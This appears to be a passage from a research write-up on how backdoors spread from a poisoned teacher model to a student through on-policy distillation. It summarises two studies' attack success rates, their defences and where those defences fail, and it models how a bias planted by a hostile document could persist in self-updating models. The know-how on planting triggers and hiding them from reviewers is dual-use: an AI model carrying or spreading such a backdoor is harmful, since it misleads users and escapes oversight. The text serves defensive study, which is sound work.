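Two studies from late 2026 tested what happens when a teacher model with a backdoor trains a clean student. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The researchers mixed a few requests containing the trigger into 1,000 clean ones, and gave the student no harmful answers to copy. When teacher and student were versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, poisoning 3% of the requests made the attack succeed about 67% of the time with the 3-billion-weight model and 50% with the 7-billion-weight model. Without the trigger, the students gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time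 and were safer than before training.

When teachers were larger than their students, the same 3% had almost no effect at first but a large one after longer training. A student with 1.5 billion weights went from near zero after 8 passes over the data to about 81% after 16. In the 3B pair, 10 poisoned requests had almost no effect for the first 8 passes but were enough to reach 67% after 16.

Luo and colleagues say the delay occurs because the teacher can directly reinforce only tokens that are already among the student's likely choices, so the two models' choices have to overlap before the harmful behaviour can spread. A test after a few rounds could therefore pass a student that is about to pick up the behaviour.

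Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that backdoors transferred with even less exposure to the trigger. When 0.5% of requests contained it, attack success was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the models. At 2%, it reached 89.2% in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ordinary training on the teacher's finished answers, which is closer to what SEAL does, gave 56.7%.

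They then trained only on the harmless answers that a student wrote, and the backdoor still spread about as strongly. The backdoor mostly disappeared when they instead averaged the teacher's predictions for matching requests with and without the trigger, which removed the difference between the two. The teacher's predictions had carried the backdoor, so a reviewer who read all of the training text would not have found it.

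SEAL's updates depend only on the text, not on such scores, so a bias can't spread this way unless an operator adds them. An operator might do so for a good reason, such as using an earlier version of the model as a teacher to limit forgetting. If that version already carried the bias from the hostile document, it could reintroduce the bias at every update. A fixed teacher keeps its backdoor, so these experiments are better evidence of how a backdoor spreads from a permanent source than of whether it would survive in a model that keeps updating its own weights.

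Both papers propose a defence. Luo and colleagues' Lazy Defense limits each score to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so that no single token can cause a large update. It doesn't require knowing the trigger. It often delayed the backdoor but didn't reliably prevent it.

Fu and colleagues instead rewrite the request. They replace uncommon words that might be triggers with synonyms, then compare the teacher's predictions for the two versions. Where the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the prediction for the rewritten request. In the Llama test, this cut the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. The best of four existing defences cut it to 30.8%. The method depends on the trigger having a synonym, and a product name like "Tarn" has none.

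### A simple model of growth and decay

The three quantities fit into a short recurrence. What follows is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $b_t$ be the strength of the bias after round $t$, for instance how many percentage points more often the model recommends the Tarn than it did before the attack. Let $k$ be the share of the bias that persists through an update on clean text. Let $c$ be the amount of biased text that the model writes for each point of bias, and $g$ the number of points it gains from training on each unit of that text. Then

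$$b_{t+1}=k\,b_t+g\,c\,b_t=(k+gc)\,b_t$$

The bias grows if $gc$ is greater than $1-k$, which means that each round reproduces more of it than was lost. Suppose the attack adds 20 points and each later update removes a tenth of the bias, so that $k=0.9$:

| Share of the bias reproduced each round ($gc$) | Bias after 10 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points |
| 0.05 | 12.0 points |
| 0.10 | 20.0 points |
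| 0.15 | 32.6 points |

Ordinary poisoning in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* corresponds to a very small $c$, and the inserted version to a large one. For a claim about one kettle in a varied stream of documents, $c$ is probably close to zero, so the bias should fade at the rate the model forgets.

An attacker who keeps supplying documents doesn't need growth. If each round's documents add another $a$ points, the recurrence becomes

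$$b_{t+1}=(k+gc)\,b_t+a$$

and, as long as $k+gc$ is below 1, the bias settles at

$$b^*=\frac{a}{1-k-gc}$$

With $k=0.9$ and $gc=0.05$, adding one point per round would hold the bias at 20 points indefinitely. Without reproduction, the same addition would hold it at 10 points.

Real models won't follow a linear rule like this. A recommendation rate can't exceed 100%, so growth must level off. The multipliers may also change with the strength of the bias. In majority voting, the leading answer tends to become more common, and the backdoors that Luo and colleagues studied stayed near zero for several passes before rising quickly. A bias that fades when weak might therefore grow once it is strong enough to shape most of what the model writes.

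Researchers could measure all three quantities with SEAL's existing code and its 200 test passages. They would first have a model learn one hostile document. To find $k$, they would train this altered model on self-edits written by a clean copy and measure how much of the bias remained. To find $c$, they would have the altered model write self-edits for the same passages and count the lines that repeat or support the document's claim. To find $g$, they would train a clean copy on those self-edits and test it for the bias. The clean copy might pick up the bias even if none of the lines mentioned the claim, and $c$ would then have to include something researchers can't count by reading the self-edits.
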